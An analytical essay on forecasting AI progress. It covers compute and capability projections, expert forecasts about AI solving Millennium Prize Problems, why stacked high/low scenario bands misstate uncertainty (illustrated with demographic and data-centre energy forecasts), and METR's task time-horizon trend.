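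| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's estimate | Range he finds defensible |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | two in three | one in three to 90% |

The 2060 estimate depends on the projection that even extremely large training runs will be affordable by then, and on the 40 years that researchers will have had to solve other problems. Karnofsky would be "mildly surprised" if transformative AI had not arrived by then. He would normally translate that into a probability of 60% to 65%, but he gives a lower one because he thinks such a large claim carries a burden of proof.

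Compute projections support late bounds better than early ones. If a crude method would work with a known amount of compute, then cheap and plentiful compute is a reason to expect success. Scarce compute is weaker evidence against success, because a better method might need much less. Karnofsky's 50% ceiling for 2036 therefore also depends on his judgement that a completely different approach is unlikely to emerge within 15 years, and that developers may need longer to assemble the right training data. Hobbhahn and Cotra have steadily moved their forecasts to earlier dates, which weakens the early bounds more than the late ones.

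### Extending benchmark trends to 2030

*AI in 2030* projects compute and capability separately. For compute, it extrapolates growth of four- to fivefold a year, which gives the largest models of 2030 about 1,000 times the training compute of those in 2025. For capability, the researchers choose benchmarks related to scientific work and keep only the scores of models that were the best when they came out. They rescale the scores so that 0 means random guessing and 1 means a perfect result. Then they fit the scores over time with an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, and levels off near the top.

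Fitting a curve to capability over time avoids choosing between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold algorithmic progress, because the curve reflects all causes of improvement together. But since the curve doesn't include compute, it can't show how capability would differ between a conservative and an aggressive compute band. Epoch AI draws a 90% prediction interval around each curve but says that the true uncertainty is larger, since the interval assumes that the S-shape is right. METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete also give a trend over time.

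The report expected AI to solve SWE-bench, a set of small bug fixes in real software, in 2026. It expected AI to solve RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks that take people about eight hours, in 2027, and said FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems with easily checked answers, could be solved as early as that year. By 2030, it expected AI to write complex scientific software from a plain description and help mathematicians turn proof sketches into formal proofs, which a computer can check. Its forecast for original mathematics was vaguer because no benchmark measured this, so there was no trend to extrapolate. It called it "plausible" that AI would prove substantial results on its own before 2030.

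Original mathematics then advanced much faster than the report's main examples suggested. An OpenAI language model resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in May 2026, and in October the company released 706 significant results at once (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). In September it had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that a smooth flow obeying the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion can, in finite time, develop a singularity, a point where the motion breaks down.

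On 1 September, OpenAI set its system to work on all six open Millennium problems. Willison (2026) reports in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that the agents had a solution after about 88 hours, and that GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and check a formal version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The 2025 report had forecast that AI would assist with that kind of work by 2030.

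The effort also used a large amount of compute that the training-compute total leaves out. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that up to 10,000 agents worked on Navier–Stokes at once and produced about 130 billion tokens (pieces of text), at a cost of millions of dollars.

It is less clear how independently the system worked. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had spent nearly a year on closely related problems with the help of Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Buckmaster says that OpenAI started only after hearing about their work. According to The Pioneer, OpenAI says that its researchers and agents saw none of that work before it was public, but concedes that it may have used anonymised records of the pair's sessions to improve its models.

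On 20 November 2026, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Williams estimates that this is probably more Lean than people have ever written. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the day after the announcement.

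In software, too, the clearest comparison is with a forecast that was too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports its panel's forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. The median expert predicted a score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one quarter's problems soon after the survey closed. The panel was also more cautious than Epoch AI about FrontierMath. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a median forecast of 75% by 2030, and only 23% of the experts expected a score of at least 90%.

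### The Millennium Prize forecast

The panel, known as LEAP, has 339 members from universities, companies and policy organisations, who also forecast whether overall progress will be slow, moderate or rapid. Between August and September 2025, LEAP asked its members for the probability that AI would solve or substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize Problem. The median answers of the 277 experts in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2040, a quarter of the experts said 81% or more and another quarter 30% or less.

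Experts with high estimates often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems. They also pointed to gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Experts with low estimates replied that Olympiad problems can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career. Mathematicians had solved only one of the seven in 25 years. Some of these experts thought AI would need an entirely new architecture to do such creative work.

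The wording of the question also lowered the estimates. "Solved" means that the Clay Mathematics Institute has recognised the solution, which requires publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years. The institute took seven years to recognise the only earlier solution, to the Poincaré conjecture. If AI only assists, five specialists must also agree that its contribution was original and important, and that the solution would probably have been impossible without it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a forecaster with a strong record who also worked on the LEAP study, says the waiting period led him to give only 2% for 2027. He gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

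The LEAP question remains open, even though AI has solved Navier–Stokes and helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI published its proof in September 2026, so the institute can't recognise it before September 2028, and the 2027 forecast will almost certainly resolve as "no".

The definition also affects how early the result looks. If we count from the proof, it came before the date by which the median expert gave it a 10% chance. If we count from recognition, and that takes seven years as it did for Poincaré, the date will be 2033. A straight line between the panel's 20% for 2030 and 60% for 2040 gives about a 32% chance by 2033, so the result wouldn't be especially early.

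Forecasters elsewhere were also surprised. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) is a stricter question, which requires AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof. As of June 2026, the median answer from 17 forecasters was December 2035. According to Williams, superforecasters, who have exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, gave a 10% chance that a further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. The mathematician Terence Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

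### How much one early result changes a probability

An early solution doesn't prove the 60% estimate wrong. The panel thought a solution by 2040 was more likely than not, and a 10% event should happen one time in ten. A single outcome also can't separate a good forecaster from an overconfident one. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0. Lower is better. If the 2040 question resolves as "yes", a forecast of 60% will score 0.16, while someone who says 99% to every question will score 0.0001 on this one.

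The result is evidence about which view of AI progress to believe. Suppose one view gave a 2% chance of a solution by the end of 2026, another gave 20%, and we thought them equally likely to be right. After the solution, the odds are ten to one in favor of the faster view, which gives it a probability of about 91%. If the two views had given 8% and 10%, the faster one would rise only to about 56%.

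A second solution within three months is weaker evidence that forecasts run low than it seems. Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis were both solved through the same recent improvement in AI, so a forecaster who underestimated that improvement would miss both. Two events with a 10% chance each would both happen only 1% of the time if they were independent, but these were not. The Forecasting Research Institute also found in September 2025 that experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three older benchmarks, MATH, MMLU and QuaLITY. Repeated misses in the same direction are better evidence than any one result, although they share causes too.

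Some LEAP experts had argued that the current generation of AI couldn't do creative mathematics at all. A single counterexample can refute a claim like that, and the 2026 proofs are strong evidence against it.

The proofs are weaker evidence about other capabilities. A computer can check every step of a formal proof, so a system can make thousands of wrong attempts and keep the one that works. Williams suggests that this skill may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, and that models able to solve the hardest problems may still struggle to plan a wedding. Progress in medicine also depends on experiments and clinical trials. Epoch AI expects that few, if any, of the drugs approved by 2030 will have benefited from AI tools, because those drugs were already in development in 2025.

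## What happens when all the assumptions move together?

Forecasters usually build an upper band by setting several inputs to their high values at once, and a lower band by setting them all to their low values, which is called stacking. Epoch AI's aggressive band, for example, combines the most expensive cluster with the most models and the most developers working near the frontier, and Epoch AI does not model interactions between its inputs. Stacking treats the inputs as perfectly correlated, so that when one is high, they all are. If the inputs are only weakly correlated, the outer bands will be much further apart than the forecaster's uncertainty about each input justifies.

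### Why stacked bands are too wide

The correlation *r* between two uncertain quantities ranges from −1 to 1. At 1 they rise and fall in exact proportion, at 0 neither helps predict the other, and at −1 one falls in exact proportion as the other rises.

Suppose a forecast is the product of *k* inputs, such as spending, performance per dollar and duration. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If the logarithm of every input has the same standard deviation σ, and every pair has the same correlation *r*, the spread of the forecast follows in four steps:

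1. The variance of a sum (its squared standard deviation) equals the sum of the variances plus twice the covariance of each pair.
2. The *k* variances add up to *k*σ².
3. There are *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs, each with covariance *r*σ². Counted twice, they add *k*(*k* − 1)*r*σ².
4. The total is *k*σ²(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), so the standard deviation of the forecast is σ√(*k*(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)).

The international guide to measurement uncertainty, JCGM (2008), gives the general version of the formula for inputs with different spreads. With equal spreads, the formula reduces to *k*σ when *r* is 1. This is the sum of the separate spreads, which is also what stacking calculates. When *r* is 0, the combined spread is only σ√*k*.

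Take three inputs, each with an 80% range that reaches half an order of magnitude above and below its median. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so each input's high value is ten times its low value. Stacked bands for the product are 1,000-fold apart. If the inputs follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, the true 80% range depends on the correlation:

| Correlation between inputs | 80% range around the median, in powers of ten | Top of range divided by bottom | Chance of an outcome outside the stacked bands |
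|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | ±0.61 | 17 | 0.2% |
| 0 | ±0.87 | 54 | 3% |
| 0.5 | ±1.22 | 280 | 12% |
| 1 | ±1.5 | 1,000 | 20% |

The upper band sets every input at its 90th percentile, but it is the 90th percentile of the forecast only in the last row. If the three inputs are independent, the chance that all of them exceed their 90th percentiles is 0.1%. The chance that their product exceeds the upper band is about 1.3%, because one very high input can make up for an ordinary one.

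Assuming independence can cause the opposite mistake. JCGM gives the example of ten 1,000-ohm resistors connected in series, all calibrated against the same standard, which is uncertain by 0.1 ohm. An error in the standard shifts all ten values in the same direction, so the total is uncertain by 1 ohm. Treating the ten errors as independent gives only 0.32 ohm.

When one input is much more uncertain than the others, it sets most of the width of the combined range, and correlation matters less. If Epoch AI's 33-fold range in spending and the 220-fold range from algorithmic progress move together, estimates of effective compute in 2030 differ more than 7,000-fold. If both ranges covered the same probability, the range covering that probability for their product would be about 600-fold if the inputs were independent and 2,400-fold if their correlation were 0.5. Even the 600-fold range is nearly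 three times as wide as the range for algorithms alone.

### Errors that persist from year to year

The formula also applies to a single growth trend over time, with the number of years *T* replacing the number of inputs, because total growth is the product of the yearly growth factors. If the forecaster has the average rate wrong, the same error recurs every year and the spread is σ*T*. If the yearly errors are independent, the spread is σ√*T*. For algorithmic progress, the 220-fold range from a persistent error would grow to 49,000-fold after ten years, and the 11-fold range from independent errors would grow to 30-fold.

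*Random Scenario Forecasts Versus Stochastic Forecasts* (Tuljapurkar, Lee and Li, 2004) compares two ways of simulating a population's future. In the first, the growth rate moves smoothly from today's rate to a final rate drawn at random from the range experts consider plausible. In the second, the growth rate fluctuates from year to year around an average. Both models had the same average rate and the same long-run variance in growth rates, and each was used to simulate 500 paths. The standard deviation of the population forecast grew in proportion to time on the smooth paths, but eventually grew only in proportion to the square root of time on the fluctuating paths. In the early years, though, the fluctuating paths usually had the wider spread, because the smooth ones had barely left today's rate.

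In most real trends, yearly errors are neither independent nor fully persistent. Tuljapurkar and colleagues regard a correlation of 0.9 between one year and the next as typical of human fertility. If yearly errors in a growth rate had that correlation, the spread after five years would be 4.6σ, compared with 5σ for fully persistent errors and 2.2σ for independent ones. After 50 years it would be 28σ, compared with 50σ and 7σ. Treating errors as fully persistent therefore badly overstates the spread in a 50-year population forecast, but it is nearly right in a five-year AI forecast if errors in AI trends last as long as errors in fertility.

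Recent forecasts of data-centre power suggest that the assumptions may move together. The research firm BloombergNEF raised its forecast of American data-centre demand in 2035 by 36% between April and December 2025, to 106 GW. *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035* (James, 2026) reported that the firm raised it again in July 2026, to 194 GW. Together the revisions multiplied the original figure by about 2.5 in 15 months, which is a large change, although two revisions would go in the same direction half the time by chance. According to Utility Dive, the firm also found that it had underestimated the capacity already installed in 2025, and an error in the starting level affects every later year of a forecast.

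Persistence also determines whether a band suits one year or a long-run average. Lee (2004), in *Quantifying Our Ignorance*, forecast American fertility with a 95% interval of 0.8 to 3.0 children per woman for a single year far in the future. The interval for the average up to that year was 1.4 to 2.6, because some of the ups and downs cancel. A high–low band wide enough for single years is therefore too wide for the average, which determines long-run population growth.

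### How demographers found the problem

Ronald Lee, an American demographer, wanted to make population forecasts with real probabilities. He planned to calculate 95% intervals for fertility and mortality and use their ends as the high and low scenarios. He gave up the plan when he realized that scenarios that combined these extremes could not have a consistent probability, however carefully he chose each input.

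Two US agencies had already shown why, without intending to. Both the Census Bureau and the Social Security Administration combined high, medium and low paths for births, deaths and immigration, but they combined them differently:

| | Census Bureau, "Highest" series | Social Security, "Low Cost" scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Fertility | High | High |
| Mortality | Low | High |
| Immigration | High | High |
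| Quantity with a wide range | Total population | Elderly people per person of working age |
| Quantity with a narrow range | Elderly people per person of working age | Total population |

Social Security chose its combination because pension finances depend mainly on the old-age dependency ratio, the number of elderly people per worker. More births add future workers and higher mortality leaves fewer pensioners, so both lower the ratio. The Census Bureau's combination of more births and longer lives gives the fastest population growth, but the effects on the ratio largely cancel because longer lives add pensioners.

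The National Research Council's *The Uncertainty of Population Forecasts* (2000) examined the Census Bureau's 1992 projections for 2050, which had a range of ±26% for the working-age population and ±27% for the elderly, but only ±3% for the ratio between them. If the errors in the two groups were independent, the range for the ratio would have been roughly ±37%. A range of ±3% requires the errors to have a correlation of about 0.99. The National Research Council notes that the Census Bureau never stated this assumption and apparently never investigated it.

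Social Security's combination of assumptions had the same defect in other quantities. Lee reports that its 1992 projections had long-run ranges of ±34% for people under 20, ±20% for those aged 20 to 64 and ±9% for those aged 65 and over. The range for the ratio of young and old people to working-age people was only ±5%.

Lee and Tuljapurkar (1994), in *Stochastic population forecasts for the United States*, measured how far off the Census ranges were. They estimated how American fertility and mortality had varied since 1900, including how long the variations lasted, and used the results to calculate probabilities for the population up to 2065. Their expected totals were close to the Census Bureau's medium projection. The widths agreed for the total population but not for its parts:

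| Quantity in 2065 | Width of the Census range compared with the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Total population | About the same |
| People aged 65 and over | Nearly three times as wide |
| People aged 85 and over | Nearly twice as wide |
| Children, or children and elderly people together, per person of working age | Less than half as wide |
| Elderly people per person of working age | One-twelfth as wide |

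The same three scenarios therefore gave a range that was about right for one quantity, too wide for the elderly population and much too narrow for the ratio. No adjustment to the high and low inputs could correct all three at once, because widening the range for the ratio would also widen the range for the elderly population. The 95% intervals have a weakness too, because they assume that fertility and mortality will vary as they did after 1900.

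Social Security chose its scenarios to give a wide range for the ratio, but the range was still too narrow. Its high path was just above the 75th percentile of Lee's later forecasts, so there was almost a one-in-four chance that the population would age more than in the agency's worst case. For the pension trust fund, the favourable scenario was too optimistic. The fund would last indefinitely under Social Security's "Low Cost" scenario, but using the agency's central assumptions, Lee found a median exhaustion date of 2032 and a 95% interval of 2022 to 2072. The "Low Cost" scenario assumes that every year is good, whereas good and bad years partly cancel in Lee's simulations because the fund's balance is a sum over many years.

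Statistics Norway's 2022 population projection has a high variant that combines high fertility, long lives and high immigration, and a low variant that combines the opposites. They project 7.09 million and 5.18 million people in 2060. Keilman (2023), in *Can We Rely on Projections of the Immigrant Population?*, simulated Norway's population 3,000 times around the projection's medium variant and found an 80% interval of 5.50 to 6.77 million. The range between the high and low variants is 1.5 times as wide. If the simulated outcomes roughly follow a bell curve, that range is about a 95% interval, although Statistics Norway gives it no probability.

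### Adding up countries

Stacking also occurs when a forecaster adds regions together. The United Nations makes the high and low variants of its population projections by setting fertility half a child per woman above or below the medium path (*Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts*, 2014). The world's high variant is the sum of the countries' high variants, so it assumes that fertility exceeds the medium path everywhere at once. Lutz and Goldstein (2004), in *How to Deal with Uncertainty in Population Forecasting?*, object that this makes extreme outcomes in many countries at once look as likely as an extreme outcome in one.

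The National Research Council compared nine rounds of UN population projections, published since 1960, with actual populations from 1965 to 1995. The range between the high and low variants contained the true world population in 70% of cases. For the world's seven major regions, the figure was under 20% when projecting five years ahead and rose to 40% at 20 years or more.

Errors in different regions partly cancelled in the world total. In forecasts made from 1970 onwards, the median correlation between two regions' errors was 0.08. If seven regions of equal size had equally uncertain populations and that correlation, the formula would give a world total with a spread 46% as wide as the stacked spread. With the median correlation of 0.29 from earlier forecasts, it would be 63% as wide. A method that makes the regional ranges too narrow can therefore still give a reasonable range for the world.

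The world range contained the true figure only about half the time at 5 or 10 years ahead, but almost always at 15 years or more. The high and low variants start from the same estimate of today's population and stay close together at first, so a small early error can put the true figure outside the range.

These low correlations do not justify treating countries as independent. *Regional Probabilistic Fertility Forecasting by Modeling Between-Country Correlations* (2012) reports that allowing for correlated errors between countries improved the coverage of regional intervals on held-out data. In UN forecasts from 1970 to 1995, the correlation between errors in birth rates and death rates was −0.63 for Europe and 0.75 for Northern America, but close to zero for the world. The Northern American figure fits Social Security's pairing of high fertility with high mortality better than the Census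 Bureau's pairing, while the European figure better fits high fertility with low mortality. The record is short, and the National Research Council could not explain the differences.

### Berkeley Lab's forecast for data centres

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, has published projections of the electricity American data centres will use in 2030, changing its assumptions both separately and together. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, estimate the number of servers of each type from industry shipment data, multiply by the power each draws, and add cooling and other overheads. Their results are in terawatt-hours (TWh), or trillions of watt-hours. Drawing one gigawatt all year uses 8.8 TWh.

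| Case | Change from the reference case | Electricity in 2030 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | None | 649 TWh | |
| Consolidated deployment | 15% fewer AI chips installed | 578 TWh | −11% |
| Low accelerator lifetime | AI chips last four years instead of five | 590 TWh | −9% |
| High ASIC | 15% more custom-designed AI chips | 664 TWh | +2% |
| High inference energy | Servers that answer users' queries draw more power when idle and are busier | 782 TWh | +21% |
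| **Compounded, low** | Every input at its lowest value | **521 TWh** | **−20%** |
| **Compounded, high** | Every input at its highest value | **843 TWh** | **+30%** |

Smith and colleagues call the compounded range a "stress test". They do not assume the inputs are correlated, and they think all of them are unlikely to reach their extremes together. The laboratory's previous report, from 2024, gave only a stacked range with no central estimate, so readers couldn't see how much each input contributed.

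The single-input cases give a rough range without stacking. If the cases are equally extreme and the inputs are independent, the percentage changes can be combined by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, separately for increases and decreases. This gives about 560 to 790 TWh. The top of this range is 1.4 times the bottom, compared with 1.6 times for the compounded range. Stacking makes only a modest difference here because one case, high inference energy, accounts for most of the upper side.

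That case itself combines two higher assumptions. It raises the idle power of servers from 20% to 30% of their maximum, and the share of their capacity in use from 20% to 30%. If a busy server drew its full rated power, either change alone would raise average power by 22%, and both together would raise it by 42%. But Smith and colleagues' explanations of the two inputs suggest that they may move in opposite directions. Operators who want fast replies keep idle servers in a more active state, which uses more power. They also buy enough servers for the busiest hours, which leaves much capacity unused at other times. A company that cares most about speed could therefore have high idle power and low utilisation.

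The compounded range can exaggerate the effect of the inputs it includes, but it is also too narrow because it leaves out developments that could shift several inputs together. Smith and colleagues don't model breakthroughs, market changes or shortages of chips and grid power, because they say that putting numbers on these would be speculation. In early 2025 the International Energy Agency used a broadly similar method and projected about 430 TWh for 2030, well below the 521 TWh lower bound. Smith and colleagues attribute the gap to different assumptions about chip shipments.

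News coverage made the compounded range more prominent. *US data centers’ electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says* (Marshall, 2026) opened with the compounded bounds, which put data centres at 9.5% to 15% of American electricity use by the end of the decade. The reporter had some reason to use them, since the laboratory itself calls them the "ultimate estimate bounds" in its summary.

### Which AI inputs really move together?

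Some AI inputs share a cause. If AI products earn a lot of money, companies can spend more on data centres, chips and power, and investors will fund more developers. If revenue disappoints, all of these will probably fall short. A forecast that treated these inputs as independent would repeat the resistor mistake and give too narrow a range. Epoch AI's aggressive band is coherent because investors who expect trillions of dollars in revenue would plausibly pay for both larger clusters and more models.

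A forecaster can also count the same uncertainty twice. If a company's budget determines how many chips it buys, multiplying a high budget by a high chip count exaggerates the total. The forecaster should vary the budget, and then only the inputs that the budget doesn't determine, such as the price of a chip.

Chips and power do not necessarily grow together, even in an AI boom. BloombergNEF made two forecasts for the United States, one based on data-centre projects and the other on expected deliveries of AI chips. Utility Dive reports that they differ by 42 GW for 2030, more than a third of the 118 GW in the project-based forecast. The chip-based forecast reaches 207 GW by 2033, while the project-based one reaches 194 GW only in 2035. Every chip in use needs power, so the gap mostly reflects uncertainty about whether chip supply will limit power use or power supply will limit chip use.

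Other inputs tend to offset each other. Smith and colleagues compared successive industry forecasts and found that the expected number of AI chips shipped in 2030 had fallen by as much as half, while expected revenue from those chips had risen. Part of the fall comes from a change in how the analysts count chips, but manufacturers are also moving to fewer, larger and more expensive chips, which draw more power. A conservative band that combines a low chip count with low power per chip would go against this trend.

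Spending and performance per dollar may also offset each other, at least for a few years. When companies want more chips than factories can make, prices rise and each dollar buys less computation. Similarly, a developer with a smaller cluster can run it for longer. Both effects would make the range for training compute narrower than if the inputs were independent, although nobody has measured how large they are.

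Epoch AI's inputs have not all moved together since early 2025. Spending, chip performance per dollar and training run length have matched or exceeded the median assumptions, while the number of notable models has fallen. This is only one episode, and a shared boom explains three of the four results. AI forecasters have only a few years of errors from which to estimate correlations. Demographers had decades of past forecasts, but even they had few independent errors because one forecast's mistakes often carried over into the next.

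Correlation can also change the central estimate when inputs act as limits. A training run needs enough power, chips and money, and the scarcest of them sets its size. Suppose a forecaster gives each a 70% chance of being sufficient for a certain run. The run is then possible 34% of the time if the chances are independent and 70% of the time if they are perfectly correlated. A forecaster who checks each input separately and finds it probably sufficient could therefore put the run in the central case even though it is probably impossible.

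## What do the bands miss when a trend breaks?

Bands can be too narrow even when a forecaster chooses a sensible range for every input and gets the correlations right. The three curves usually differ only in slope, and all of them assume that the process behind the trend will continue. A trend break is a change in that process, such as developers finding a better use for their chips than one very large training run.

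Suppose a forecast's outer bands contain 80% of outcomes while the trend continues but only 30% after it breaks, and the trend has a 10% chance of breaking each year.

1. The chance of no break in five years is 0.9⁵, or 59%, which leaves a 41% chance of at least one.
2. Futures without a break contribute 59% × 80%, or 47 percentage points of coverage.
3. Futures with a break contribute 41% × 30%, or 12 points.
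4. Real coverage is about 60%, so the bands miss twice as often as their label implies.

Over ten years, the chance of no break falls to 35% and coverage falls to 47%. Widening the bands to allow for larger ordinary errors isn't enough to restore 80% coverage. Even if the bands caught every outcome in futures without a break, five-year coverage would reach only 71%. To reach 80%, the forecaster has to estimate where a break might lead and extend the bands that far.

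The 30% figure averages over early and late breaks, which have very different effects. If growth in training compute fell from 4.6-fold to 2-fold a year with one year of the forecast left, compute would end 2.3 times below the trend. With four years left, it would end 28 times below.

Epoch AI's outer bands allow for some breaks in trend. In the conservative band, for example, spending levels off. But in all three bands the owner of the largest cluster uses it for one very large run, and that assumption failed within months of the forecast.

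### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection. In post-training, developers shape its behaviour, increasingly through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task. Until 2025, most of the growth in training compute came from pretraining.

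According to Transformer, each new GPT model had been roughly 100 times larger than the one before, and on that trend GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for pretraining. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a fifteenth of that. Epoch AI also concludes that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released earlier the same year, because OpenAI was focusing on post-training.

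Pretraining was still working when developers changed course. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, by tmychow, supports this with eight Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, that Meta released within eight months of 2024. They came out so close together that differences in their scores mostly reflect compute rather than better algorithms. GPT-4.5 used ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4 and did at least as well as the Llama models would predict. Developers changed course because they had found cheaper ways to improve their models, so a forecaster who watched only whether extra compute still helped would have had no warning.

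OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, even though its final training run shrank between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Epoch AI thinks developing GPT-5, including experiments, probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5. Experiments had already used most of OpenAI's compute in 2024, as Epoch AI reports from press coverage. So a band for either spending or final training compute gives little information about the other.

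Epoch AI expected the drop to be temporary and forecast that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5. Developers can scale up reinforcement learning for a while with little extra compute, but then the whole run has to grow again. If reinforcement learning starts at 1% of pretraining compute, a tenfold increase adds only 9% to the total. A second tenfold increase brings reinforcement learning level with pretraining and nearly doubles the total, and a third multiplies the total by 5.5.

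Some forecasters expected this kind of shift. In April 2025, Dean projected that by the end of 2027 the leading company would spend only about 20% of its compute on training runs. Research experiments would take 35%, and generating synthetic training data another 20%. He still expected training runs to use more than 20 times as much compute as in 2024, because the company's total would grow so fast. If he is right, the largest run will keep growing, but more slowly than the company's total compute.

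### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, publishes the best-known trend in AI capability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task on which it should succeed half the time. The length of a task is the time a human expert needs for it, and the model itself may finish much sooner. METR obtains the horizon in three steps:

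1. It pays skilled people to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where no reliable time exists, it uses an expert's estimate.
2. It runs each AI model on the same tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
3. It fits a logistic curve, which falls from near 100% to near 0% as tasks get longer, and reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

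The horizon has grown exponentially, but the rate depends on which years go into the fit. In January 2026, METR (2026) published doubling times for three periods. The table applies each to the 5.3-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025.

| Models included in the fit | Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
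| All since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 19 hours | 70 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 37 hours | 250 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 92 hours | 1,600 hours |

A forecaster could label these rows conservative, central and aggressive. They use the same data and kind of curve, and differ only in the starting date. The top and bottom rows are 22-fold apart after two years and about 2,300-fold apart after five.

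METR's interval for the doubling time over the whole record runs from 162 to 223 days, which excludes both faster estimates. METR explains that its intervals reflect how much the result might change with a new set of tasks. They don't account for the possibility that the trend changed speed partway through.

Part of the apparent acceleration comes from the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, steepening the trend. The time scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly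 more difficult for AI, so going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Time horizons passed through that range between GPT-4, at under 4 minutes, and Claude Sonnet 3.7, at an hour, so a trend fitted from 2023 or 2024 includes growth that may not continue at the same rate.

Other choices affect the level of the horizon more than its growth. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times never changed the doubling time by more than 10%. But a systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be biased if METR's stronger testers tended to take the harder tasks, and the public data aren't enough to tell whether they did. METR (2026) found in a March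 note that reasonable alternatives to the logistic curve lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35%.

METR tried linear and hyperbolic curves, but the exponential fitted much better. It rejects an S-shaped curve because it has seen no slowdown, and because the early part of such a curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data would give very different ceilings. This is a good reason not to publish a ceiling, but it also means that nobody can tell from the data how near a ceiling is.

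On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted the longest 50% time horizon on METR's trend at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours, a median of 24 and an 80th percentile of 40. The long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours, but she raised her median because recent growth might be faster. METR then estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, written in March, Cotra (2026) judged that her forecasts for software already looked much too conservative. The Opus 4.6 estimate was weak evidence on its own because its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on the task suite it used.

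METR then built a harder suite and published the results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), The Information's account of the results, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A working week is about 40 hours, which is Cotra's 80th percentile. That percentile implied a doubling time of about four and a half months from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards, slower than the rate METR now reports. The comparison is rough because the tasks have changed, and an outcome near the 80th percentile doesn't mean the forecast failed. But the result does suggest that the faster recent rate was a better guide to 2026 than the full record.

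The exponential trend may still describe only one kind of work. The new suite includes tasks that need judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did much worse on them. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, so a trend based on checkable tasks may not carry over to choosing a research direction.

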